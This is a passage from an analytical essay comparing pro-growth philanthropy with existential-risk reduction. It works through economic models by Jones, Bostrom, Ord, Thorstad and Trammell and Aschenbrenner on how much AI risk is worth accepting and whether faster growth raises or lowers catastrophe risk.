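with the value of life measured in years of consumption. At the start this gives 0.01 × 6 = 0.06, which is less than 0.10, so society goes ahead. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable in terms of consumption, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year.

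How soon a year of life becomes worth ten times annual consumption depends on how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer, which is called the curvature of utility. With a curvature of 1 (logarithmic utility), consumption must first rise 55-fold. This takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that period is one in three. Jones called this willingness to gamble surprising in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR.

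With a curvature of 2, each doubling of income cuts the value of the next dollar to a quarter. Society should then stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the accumulated risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never start, for any curvature of 1 or more, because 0.02 × 6 is more than 0.10.

In Jones's second model, the risk occurs only once, when society adopts AI. Growiec and Prettner make a similar calculation. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that a planner maximising total expected welfare would accept.

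| What AI brings if it goes well | Curvature 1 (logarithmic, or very nearly) | Curvature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jones: 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% |
| Jones: infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% |
| Jones: 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% |
| Growiec and Prettner: 30% growth | 45% | 0.001% |

Infinite consumption adds little when the curvature of the utility function is 2. In Jones's units, a year of life at today's consumption is worth 6, and no amount of consumption can raise that above 7. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually provide most of the extra point anyway. Over the discounted future, infinite consumption is therefore worth only about 8% more than ordinary growth, and a 7% chance of extinction would cancel that gain.

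The curvature of utility also affects how much growth work matters after AGI. If utility is logarithmic, a reform's percentage gains can be as valuable after AGI as before, and big gambles to hasten AGI look acceptable. If curvature is 2, AGI makes most of those gains nearly worthless, but extra consumption is also a poor reason to risk extinction. It is therefore inconsistent for a growth advocate to dismiss ordinary reforms because people will soon be too rich to care, while citing those same riches as a reason to rush AGI.

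Growiec and Prettner's tiny figure for a curvature of 2 is less informative than it looks. They treat death as equivalent to living at a minimum subsistence income, and their tables imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that minimum. On these assumptions, a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. People in their model already enjoy more than 99.99% of the highest possible welfare, so hardly any gamble could be worthwhile.

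At a curvature of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the accepted risk is 0.28%. (Their text says 0.0028%, but the table gives 0.0028 as a fraction.) Keeping their growth and discount rates but using Jones's value of life raises the accepted risk to about 16%. At a curvature of 2, the same change gives about 8%. So the argument that faster growth does not justify large risks still holds, but Growiec and Prettner's accepted risk is close to zero mostly because of how they measure the value of being alive.

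Sytsma estimates that forgoing Agent World until 2045 would cost the equivalent of 1.2 to 2.8 years of present GDP. At Jones's value of $250,000 for each year of life, a 40-year-old American's remaining life is worth about $10 million, well over 100 times the country's GDP per head. An added risk of death of between 1% and 2.5% for everyone would therefore cancel the economic gain. This calculation leaves out anything AI might bring after 2045, but it also leaves out everyone not yet born.

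### Longer lives and whom to count

Better health changes the calculation more than money does. If AI halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years instead of 100, the existential risk people would accept in Jones's model, at a curvature of 2, rises from 4.9% to 29%. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra dollars do when people are already rich, and they are also what extinction would take away.

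Caring more about future generations can lower or raise the risk Jones accepts, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. With infinite consumption and a curvature of 2, discounting the future much less lowers the accepted risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, because more is at stake. If AI halves death rates, the accepted risk rises to 91%, because every later generation also lives longer. But Jones compares using AI now with never using it. Someone who cares about the distant future could instead wait until AI is safer and still secure longer lives for nearly all the people who will ever live. Jones acknowledges that waiting might be better if it lowers the risk.

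Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day, so for this group refusing to build superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, is dangerous too. He compares it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. Without superintelligence, he gives the average person 40 more years. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

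(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom does not recommend launching at a 97% risk if waiting can lower the risk. In his model 2.5% of people die in each year of delay, so waiting is worthwhile only while safety is improving fast enough to make up for those deaths. In the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is 9.4 years and the risk at launch is about 19%. If safety work removes half of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is 3.9 years and the risk at launch is about 3%. If the risk never falls, it is best to launch immediately.

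Discounting the future by 3% a year favours a later launch in Bostrom's model, because most of the extra centuries of life are far away. The delay rises from 9.4 years to 11.3, and with a 50% risk that never falls, it is best not to launch at all. Giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent under present circumstances. This is a fair reading of part of the paper. When Bostrom lets the planner choose both the speed of development and the length of the pause, the best plan is often to reach AGI sooner than would happen by default. He expects safety research to improve quickly once researchers can study the finished system, so he favours reaching AGI fast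 and then pausing, usually for months or a few years, before deploying it. If competition prevents the pause, hurrying leads to an earlier launch without the safety improvements meant to justify it.

Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of his 2026 analysis, and says that a complete judgement would need to consider other factors. His 2003 case for accepting a delay of millions of years counted all possible future people, and most of the difference between that delay and one of a few years comes from whom he counts. Growth advocates who justify their work by how it benefits distant descendants cannot easily adopt the 2026 argument for speed, because it gives those descendants no weight.

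Even a donor who cares only about people alive now has little reason to spend the next dollar on speeding up AGI. Bostrom thinks the date of AGI is hard to change, because it depends on technical difficulty and on investment that competition already drives. He thinks company leaders and governments may have more choice over how long to pause before deployment, and that a small change in the length of that pause probably matters more than a similar change in AGI's arrival date.

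## How the length of the future changes the comparison

Growth work needs time to compound, but a very long future does not favour it. Cowen made this point in a lecture at Stanford and again in a 2020 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Tyler Cowen – The Great Reset*. The argument of *Stubborn Attachments* requires a time horizon that is neither too short nor too long. If civilisation might last for ages, he said, you end up caring about safety and not much about growth.

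At Stanford, Cowen guessed that advanced civilisation had another 600 or 700 years. On the podcast he remembered saying 700 or 800, and called the estimate semi-joking but also semi-serious. His reason is that the chance of a major war, though small in any one year, accumulates over time, and he asks what will happen when a nuclear weapon costs $50,000. He argues that civilisation as we know it may not last, but doesn't claim that every human will die.

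This reasoning fits a small, constant hazard rate. If civilisation has the same chance h of ending each year, it lasts 1/h years on average, so an average span of 650 years implies a hazard of 1/650, or about 0.15% a year. Civilisation then has an 86% chance of surviving a century, a 46% chance of surviving 500 years and a 21% chance of surviving a thousand.

A yearly hazard of 0.15% only slightly reduces the expected value of growth work, because civilisation would have an 89% chance of lasting through Clancy's 74-year wait for the benefits of science. With his 2% yearly chance of upheaval, mostly from AI, that chance falls to 22%. Early AGI therefore threatens the value of a reformer's work far more than Cowen's wars do.

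Cowen's guess also implies a 14% chance that civilisation ends within a century. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. These estimates are similar, though they cover slightly different events, since a civilisation can collapse and recover. Ord and Cowen disagree mainly about what comes afterwards. Ord thinks humanity could last for millions of years if it gets through its present dangers, whereas Cowen expects the danger to continue until civilisation ends.

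Growth work also does badly when the future is short. If civilisation had ten years left and nobody could prevent its end, donors would do more good by relieving hardship now than by funding growth. If somebody could prevent the end, doing so would matter more than either.

### Bostrom's argument for safety over speed

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with a seemingly overwhelming argument for settling space quickly. Stars are burning energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support happy lives. Bostrom counts about 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If 10 billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling them would prevent more than 10 trillion lives. If computers could run human minds, the figure would be about 10^29 lives.

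On Conversations with Tyler, Cowen guessed that the Earth would have about 10 billion people for some centuries, but not for 50,000 years. Over 650 years, that would be roughly 80 billion lives. A one-second delay wastes over a hundred times as many by Bostrom's lower estimate.

Bostrom counts economic productivity among the things that advance technology, so growth work seems to share this enormous payoff. But he draws the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is 10 million years. That is where the exchange rate quoted to Crawford comes from. The delays that anyone can realistically cause or prevent last years or decades. A utilitarian should therefore minimise existential risk and pay almost no attention to speed. (Many later writers use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction, but Bostrom meant the cost of delay.)

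The argument assumes that welfare adds up across people and that later people count as much as earlier ones, or nearly so. Bostrom says it works equally well for someone who values relationships, character or beauty. It fails for someone who cares only about people already alive. On that view, extinction means the loss of about 40 years of life for each person alive now, which Bostrom puts in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. If some of these people might live long enough to enjoy the distant future, speed also becomes important, as in his 2026 paper.

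Cowen doesn't expect people to settle the stars, because he thinks the speed of light and the difficulty of travel will keep them on Earth. But Bostrom's conclusion doesn't depend on space travel. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord notes that a typical species lasts about a million years and that the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion. Even if humanity lasts only a million years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10,000 years. To avoid this conclusion, Cowen has to argue that the future will be short, and he bases that argument on the risk of war.

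### What a year of progress is worth

Ord has also found a gap in the case for progress that exists even without a comparison to safety work. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he imagines a burst of activity that permanently puts science, technology, wealth and values one year ahead. Life has tended to get better, so people in most later years would be better off. But humanity will end at some point, and the value of the head start depends on whether that end also comes earlier.

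Suppose humanity has four years left, and quality of life in those years is 1, 2, 3 and 4. Quality of life would have been 5 in a fifth year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Progress a year ahead, same end date | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| Progress a year ahead, end a year earlier | 2 | 3 | 4 | – | 9 |

If something outside human control fixes the end date, such as the death of the sun, humanity swaps a year of value 1 for a year of value 5. If progress itself brings the end, for example through an invention that destroys whoever discovers it, the end comes a year sooner, and people live through the same years as before, minus the first. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, which gets you to the best songs sooner but means you hear one fewer.

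His general formulas use v₀ for the value of a year now, v_end for the value of a year at the end, and δ for the number of years gained:

- end date fixed: gain ≈ (v_end − v₀) × δ
- end date moves too: gain ≈ −v₀ × δ

The length of the future appears in neither formula. A head start lasts for ever, yet it is worth no more in a future of a billion years than in one of a million, unless life reaches greater heights in the longer one. Better odds of survival, by contrast, multiply the value of everything that follows. If the end date is fixed and life spends most of its time on a plateau far above today's level, a one-year advance is worth about as much as one extra year of the future:

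| Years left | Proportional rise in the chance of survival that matches a one-year advance |
|---|---|
| 650 | 0.15% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 0.0001% |

Ord thinks that advancing all progress by a year might take an effort comparable to everyone on Earth working for a year. A one-in-a-million improvement in survival seems much easier. On Cowen's horizon, the improvement in survival needed to match a year of progress is over a thousand times larger, so the comparison is much closer.

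Growth advocates can reply that they want a permanently faster rate, not a one-off head start. Ord calls this a speed-up, and it can be worth more the longer the future lasts. But if someone else would have made the same improvement later, what looks like a speed-up is only a head start. Farming, for instance, arose independently in at least five parts of the world.

Rapid growth also has to stop eventually. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad calculates that 2.1% annual growth would raise today's average income of $12,000 to more than 10^100 dollars a year within 110 centuries. Once living standards level off, faster growth has only brought the plateau sooner. If reaching it takes 1,000 years, going 1% faster saves about ten years. The plateau might then last a million years, but faster growth would not raise living standards during that time.

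### Replies to Ord

Ord doesn't claim that progress is bad, and he takes no position on which kind of ending is more likely. A growth advocate can therefore ask how likely a fixed end date has to be. If its probability is q, the expected gain from a one-year advance is

q × (v_end − v₀) − (1 − q) × v₀ = q × v_end − v₀

In the four-year example, v_end is 5 and v₀ is 1, so the advance is worthwhile if q is above 20%. If life at the end will be 100 times as good as now, q only needs to be above 1%. This seems the best reply to Ord, because it requires very little confidence about how humanity ends. It helps Cowen less, because he expects humanity to destroy its own civilisation within centuries and doubts that life can become more than about twice as good as today.

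A Substack post, *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. A civilisation that lasts until some outside force ends it has probably spread widely, governed itself well and had a long time to improve. Most of the value therefore lies in futures with a fixed end, so we should act as if we are in one. According to the post, this argument fails if, for example, futures with self-inflicted endings are 15 times as likely as those with a fixed end, but futures with a fixed end are only 10 times as valuable.

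The post compares the wrong quantities, though. By Ord's formula, the value of a year's advance depends on how good life is at the end compared with now, not on the total value of the future. A civilisation that lasts a billion years at slightly above today's standard gains almost nothing from advancing by a year.

Ord himself raises the possibility that humanity runs some danger every year simply by remaining at its present stage. Jumping ahead a year would then skip a year of that danger, which could make the advance worthwhile even if every later danger arrives sooner. He also accepts that progress may be better than stagnation, and that an advance is good if life today is bad on balance, as it might be if we count animals on factory farms.

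No actual policy advances everything equally. Permitting reform does not advance moral norms, and a science grant may do more for weapons than for diplomacy. Ord thinks work on progress can beat existential-risk reduction over the long term only through such uneven effects, for example by producing better defensive technology or wiser institutions. By that standard, growth advocates should choose reforms partly by how they affect risk, an approach much closer to differential progress than to maximising growth.

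### Thorstad's objection to the longtermists

Thorstad argues that existential-risk work is worth far less than Bostrom and Ord suppose, and that high estimates of risk weaken their case further. He starts with a simple model, which he credits to Ord, in which every century has the same probability r of extinction and every century that humanity survives is worth v.

Call the expected value of the future V. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r. If it does, it gets v and then faces exactly the same prospects again:

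V = (1 − r) × (v + V), which gives V = v × (1 − r)/r

The whole future is worth four centuries like this one if r is 20%, and almost a thousand if r is 0.1%.

Now suppose a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries alone. The chance of survival rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v + V, which equals v/r. So

gain = (f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is, because a higher risk gives a project more to remove but also shortens the future that it saves. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% therefore does as much good as halving it from 2% to 1%. Even a project that removes all of this century's risk gains only v, one century's worth of value. Removing a single percentage point is worth less when the risk is higher. It is worth 0.5v if the risk is 2%, but only 0.05v if it is 20%.

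Cowen's future is very close to this model. In it, a project that cut this century's risk by a tenth would add about ten years to civilisation's expected life. In Jones's figures a year of life is worth six years of consumption, so at today's living standards those ten years are worth about as much as making everyone 10% richer for the whole 650 years. That would be an extraordinary success for growth work, since permanently doubling the world's researchers raises productivity by 24% at most. But a tenth of all existential risk is also a lot to remove, so the choice between growth and safety work depends on what the next dollar can achieve in each. If living standards keep rising, the case for safety work is stronger, because the extra years will be better than today's.

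Thorstad tries several ways to rescue the longtermists. He keeps the risk at 20% and asks what removing a tenth of it is worth:

- If each century is better than the last by a constant amount, the gain rises from 0.1v to 0.5v.
- If value grows with the square of time, the gain is 4.5v. If it grows with the cube, as it might if humanity spread through space in every direction, the gain is about 60v.
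- If the project removes a tenth of the risk in every future century as well, the gain is about 0.56v. Removing 90% of the risk in every century gains 45v.

None of these values is astronomical. Enormous values appear only when the risk is tiny. For example, the same project is worth 5 million v if the risk is 0.02% a century and value grows with the square of time.

### The time of perils

Longtermists can have a high risk now and a vast future if the danger is temporary. This is the time-of-perils hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan: technology gives a species the means to destroy itself, and it either perishes or learns to manage them. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then falls permanently to a lower level, s. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is now worth

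f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v × (1 − s)/s

The first term is never more than v. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future. The table gives the value of removing a tenth of a 20% risk, measured in centuries like the present one.

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
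|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

(Thorstad's text gives 160 for a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula and table give 16.) Safety work is hugely valuable only if the perils end soon and the later risk is very low. If the perils last 50 centuries, the value is 0.1 in every row. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who faces the same odds every day for a year. The first should do all they can to survive until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time.

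Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the risk to fall. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, more patient and more united. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting the world would multiply the number of people their governments care about by at most twenty. He thinks longtermists need a far larger change in priorities. Settling Mars would protect against asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risk at one in 10,000 a century, and an engineered virus could travel to Mars on a spaceship. Thorstad also questions the argument that a richer world will spend enough on safety to reduce the risk.

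These objections show that nobody has established that risk will fall greatly and stay low, but they don't show that such a fall is unlikely. Of the reasons to expect one, Thorstad sets aside the most relevant to AI for lack of space.

### Whether AGI could end the perils

Bostrom has suggested that advanced AI could end the perils by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every existential risk. If so, the AGI timeline largely determines N. With a later risk of 0.1%, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 20 centuries if AGI ends the perils within a hundred years, but 2.8 centuries if it takes a thousand years. Short timelines therefore raise the value of preventing catastrophe now, whether from AI, a virus or a war.

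For those numbers to hold, AGI would need to cut the risk from 20% a century to 0.1% and keep it there for hundreds of centuries. Alignment alone does not guarantee this, because AI systems that faithfully obey rival governments would leave the danger of war in place and might help to build worse weapons. A single authority could prevent war, but it would itself be an existential catastrophe if it had bad values and nobody could remove it.

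Existential risk may fall after AGI even if AGI does nothing to protect us. Ord and many others attribute much of this century's risk to misaligned AI, and that danger may be over for good if humanity survives the arrival of AGI. But if the remaining dangers come to 5% a century, the future after AGI is worth only 19 centuries like this one, and removing a tenth of the original 20% risk is worth about 0.4 of a century. Safety work has astronomical value only if nearly every other danger falls as well.

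### Small probabilities of vast value

Someone can doubt that civilisation will last very long and still find that the possibility dominates the calculation. Suppose they give civilisation a 99% chance of lasting another 650 years and a 1% chance of lasting another million. The expected length is then about 10,600 years, and 94% of it comes from the million-year outcome.

This kind of reasoning leads to strange choices when taken far enough. Bostrom's more cautious figures imply about 10^30 lives over a billion years. A 1 in 10^20 chance of securing that future would be worth 10 billion lives, so a donor who maximises expected value should prefer it to saving everyone now alive. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and the same objection can be made against Bostrom's claim that even the slightest effect on the chance of survival outweighs any effect on timing. Cowen makes the same complaint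 about space settlement, calling it a kind of Pascal's wager in which the world we live in no longer matters much.

One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as the 2% that Whitaker attributes to Cowen. This changes little if the risk never falls. At a constant 0.15% a year, the chance of surviving drops below 2% after about 2,500 years, and the years after that contribute only 2% of the expected total. The threshold matters more to someone who thinks the danger will probably continue but might end. If they give the vast, safe future a 10% chance, it stays above the threshold and still dominates the calculation, but if they give it 1%, they ignore it and growth work becomes competitive again.

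To ignore the vast future on these grounds, a person must be at least 98% sure that humanity will never reach lasting safety. Neither Cowen's semi-joking estimate nor Thorstad's doubts can justify that much confidence. But the 2% threshold is arbitrary, and it would be odd for someone's whole view of philanthropy to reverse when their estimate of the chance of lasting safety moves from 1.9% to 2.1%.

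It also matters which probability the threshold applies to. A one-in-six chance of catastrophe is well above it. One of Crawford's commenters guessed that the AI-safety community could reduce the risk by 3 percentage points, which is also above the threshold, though a reduction of half a point would not be. Any single donation is very unlikely to prevent extinction, but most contributions to a large joint effort, including a vote in a national election, are also very unlikely to decide the outcome. A rule against acting on such odds would also forbid most donations to a campaign for housing or permitting reform, since hardly any of them decide whether the law passes.

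## Whether faster growth raises or lowers AI risk

Growth work and existential-risk work counteract each other if faster growth makes catastrophe more likely. If faster growth makes catastrophe less likely, every success in housing or science policy also reduces the risk somewhat, and advocates of the two have much less to disagree about.

### Yudkowsky's case for slower growth

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, asked whether slower economic growth might be good news. He still believed that growth accounted for much of human well-being in any future of steady technological progress. But he expected the outcome to depend on a race between safety research and capability research, which makes AI more powerful. Safety research seemed to him more mathematical, with each insight building on the last, so extra people could not speed it up much. He thought capability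 researchers could combine pieces that separate teams made at the same time, and that they gained more from computing power.

Suppose safety research takes 30 years because each insight depends on the one before, while capability research takes 600 researcher-years of work that can be divided among people. With 20 capability researchers, both are finished in 30 years. If faster growth pays for ten more, AGI arrives after 20 years, when safety research still needs another ten. Yudkowsky said he would prefer a world where unsafe AI was due in 2055 rather than 2035. He knew that safety research would get more resources in a richer economy, but so would the rest of the AI field.

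He was asking whether a conscientious person should take opportunities to help growth or pass them up. He wasn't proposing that anyone sabotage the economy, which he thought would achieve little and could easily go wrong.

Katja Grace, another researcher on AI risk, granted his assumptions about the two kinds of research and argued that they favour growth. If the population stays the same, economic growth means each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence the work that several would otherwise have split between them. In the example above, if everyone in both fields becomes 50% more productive, safety and capability are both ready after 20 years, so the race ends sooner without safety falling behind.

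Grace is right about growth that saves researchers time. Her reply is weaker if a richer economy also has more AI researchers and more computers for them to use, which it probably does.

Paul Christiano, also an AI safety researcher, objected that Yudkowsky's argument depended on a long list of claims. He gave each claim at most a 50% chance of being true, and all of them together less than 1%. Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look improbable, even one that has already happened, such as a moon landing, by splitting it into enough steps. This is a fair answer because the claims are related and there may be other routes to the same conclusion. But Christiano's other objection, that extra growth would do little harm even if every claim were true, is harder to dismiss.

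Part of Yudkowsky's argument is out of date. He was thinking of safety research as work on a theory of how an AI could rewrite itself without changing its goals. Much safety research now consists of experiments on existing models. Many teams can run these experiments at once, and they need a lot of computing power. Some of the people who replied to him also thought stagnation would make politics more bitter and governments less inclined to cooperate or listen to cautious experts.

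### Passing through dangerous stages sooner

The most developed case that growth lowers existential risk began as a 2019 draft by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which he later rebuilt with the economist Philip Trammell. Their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), starts with a model in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. This is state risk, which builds up for as long as a society stays at a given stage, like the danger from existing nuclear weapons.

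Their central equations come down to this:

- chance of surviving for ever = e^(−X)
- X = the sum, over all stages, of yearly hazard × years spent at that stage

Faster growth leaves the hazard at each stage as it was and reduces the years spent there, so X falls.

Suppose a society faces a hazard of 0.1% a year for 50 years, then 0.5% for 50 years, then 0.1% for another 50, and is safe after that. The total hazard, X, is 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.35, and the chance of survival is 70%. If the society moves 25% faster, each stage lasts 40 years, X falls to 0.28, and the chance of survival rises to 76%. The faster society looks more reckless between years 40 and 50, because it is already in the dangerous middle stage while the slower one is still in the first.

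A society that stops at the first stage faces a 0.1% risk of catastrophe every year forever, so catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine an event that sends the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would probably end in catastrophe.

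Growth can take centuries to become the safer choice, though. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* objected that if today's risk is low and the coming peak is very high, stagnation might be better. In the example, the society that stops has a 90% chance of lasting a century, compared with 74% for the one that continues at the original speed, and it remains the safer of the two for about 350 years. In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) accept that concern for the short term can justify slowing technology down. This reverses the usual positions, because longtermists then have a reason to speed technology up, while people who care about the next few generations have a reason to delay it.

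The longtermist's reason to hurry holds only if there is a safe stage to reach. If the hazard never falls far enough, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed. Faster growth then cannot make catastrophe more likely, but it can bring the date forward.

### Why richer people might buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model gives a reason to expect safer stages. Society can now give up some consumption for safety, for instance by banning a risky production method or paying to detect new diseases:

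- consumption = A × x
- hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep. The simulation sets α to 1 and β to 2, so doubling A doubles the hazard if x stays the same, and halving x cuts the hazard to a quarter if A stays the same. A society that doubles its technology and spends the whole gain on safety would consume as much as before and face half the hazard.

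How much should it give up? A planner weighs an extra bit of consumption against the chance of losing everything. Once some spending on safety is worthwhile, the best policy keeps the hazard at

hazard = C^(1−γ) / (β × V)

where C is consumption, γ is the curvature of utility and V is the value of civilisation's future, discounted in the ordinary way. With a curvature of 1.5, quadrupling consumption halves the hazard, and a rise in V lowers it further. When people are poor, an extra dollar means so much to them that they spend nothing on safety, and the hazard rises with technology. Later they have more to lose and need the next dollar less. Works in Progress' *Securing posterity*, Aschenbrenner's account for general readers, notes that people today will sacrifice far more to prevent deaths than people would a century ago.

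Risk therefore rises and then falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed it for inequality, and have found something like it for pollution. Faster growth reduces risk here because it brings forward the years when people spend heavily on safety, and because the prospect of a richer future raises V, which justifies more caution today.

The result holds only if γ is above 1. With logarithmic utility, where γ equals 1, the hazard still falls, but so slowly that the yearly risks add up without limit and catastrophe is certain. This is a problem for growth advocates, because a reform's percentage gains stay valuable in a much richer world only if utility is logarithmic.

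Growth must also stay fast enough. In the simulated version of the model, an economy that grows by the same amount each year, instead of the same percentage, gets rich too slowly to survive.

The simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and technology grows by 2% a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's hazard at 0.1% a year, a figure they take from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics. The hazard peaks at just under 0.2% in about 25 years, and humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead today would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

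That is a small benefit for such a large advance in technology. The jump makes technology 22% more productive everywhere at once, and by the formula Davidson uses, permanently doubling the number of researchers in the world would take a century to do as much. One of Crawford's commenters hoped for 3 points from AI-safety work, which would be about four times the benefit of the jump. Safety advocates can also change policy without waiting for people to get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a proportional rise in technology affects safety policy about as much as a similar proportional cut in the rate at which the planner discounts the future. Technology takes 35 years to double at 2% growth, and persuading a government to discount the future less might be quicker.

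Thorstad considers this the best argument for the time of perils, according to a *Summary* of his paper. He replied to an earlier version, Aschenbrenner's *Existential risk and growth* (2020), which ties risk to consumption. Thorstad thinks technology probably causes the worst dangers, in which case the model gives little reason to expect them to shrink. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* partly defends the model on the grounds that knowing how to build a nuclear weapon harms nobody until someone builds one.

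The 2024 version makes the hazard depend on technology directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers Thorstad's objection. It answers the part about consumption, but they still assume that β is greater than α, which means that spending on safety can always reduce risk by more than new technology raises it. In his 2019 draft, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows steeply with the size of the economy and research quickly gets harder.

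### When the danger is in the experiment

Much of the danger from AGI may come from building it and first switching it on. This is a transition risk, which a society faces once, when it moves from one stage to the next.

Suppose progress requires five dangerous experiments, each with a 2% chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving all five is 0.98^5, or 90%, whether they take 50 years or 25, because running an experiment sooner doesn't change its risk. Stopping after the third would raise the chance of survival to 94%. If hurrying makes people careless and raises the risk of each experiment to 3%, the chance of surviving all five falls to 86%.

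Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this by making the hazard proportional to the speed of technological change raised to the power ζ. Doubling the speed then multiplies the total risk from a given set of discoveries by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference. If ζ is 1.5, doubling the speed raises the risk by 41%.

A cautious society does better because it spends more on safety when the danger is greater. Once it has begun to give up consumption for safety, acceleration lowers risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's β and γ. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn against relying on this result. In their formula, one safety measure can cover several experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new viruses works that way, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. AI probably involves some of both, since companies can share a method for aligning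 models but must still test each new one. The limit also applies only after safety spending begins, which in the simulation is still 25 years away.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high" (abstract, December 2025 version). Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, explains that transition risk lowers the safest growth rate if running experiments faster makes them more dangerous, but any state risk keeps that rate above zero.

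The safest speed of progress could fall anywhere in a wide range above zero. If doubling the speed doubles the total transition risk and halves the total state risk, the safest speed is today's speed multiplied by the square root of the ratio of state risk to transition risk, with both risks measured at today's speed. These two risks make up X in the table.

| State risk | Transition risk | Safest speed | Chance of survival at today's speed | At the safest speed |
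|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.05 | Twice today's | 78% | 82% |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | Half of today's | 78% | 82% |
| 0.01 | 0.24 | A fifth of today's | 78% | 91% |

All three rows fit the claim that the safest growth rate is positive. Whether the world should speed up depends on which kind of risk is larger. One of the lower rows will usually describe the view of someone who thinks AGI is the main danger.

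In *AI acceleration*, published in Faster, Please!, the growth advocate James Pethokoukis reads the 2024 paper as a case for faster AI. If developing AI safely takes ten steps, he writes, taking them in five years instead of 20 means less exposure to risk. This is true if the danger at each stage lasts as long as the stage does, but not if it comes from the step itself. The paper's result also applies to speeding up all technology together, including safeguards, so it does not support speeding up AI alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, because growth makes people safer in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

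### When policy fails

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also show how faster growth can lower the chance of survival. Suppose safety measures improve over time at a pace that technology cannot change. The hazard at time t is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x = (1 + t)^(−2) falls as safety measures improve. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the total hazard over all time is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

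This is close to what Yudkowsky feared. If safety research takes a certain number of years regardless of spending, faster growth brings dangerous AI sooner without making the safety research finish any earlier. His argument and the growth model differ mainly on whether faster economic growth also speeds up safety research.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that slowing down lowers the total risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of getting rich sooner. There are good reasons to think that policy does fail badly. The first one given in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh, is that future people cannot vote, sue or pay for their own protection. Each country also hopes that others will pay to reduce the risk, because everyone benefits when anyone does.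 AI companies keep the profits from more powerful systems, but much of the benefit of their safety work goes to rivals and the public.

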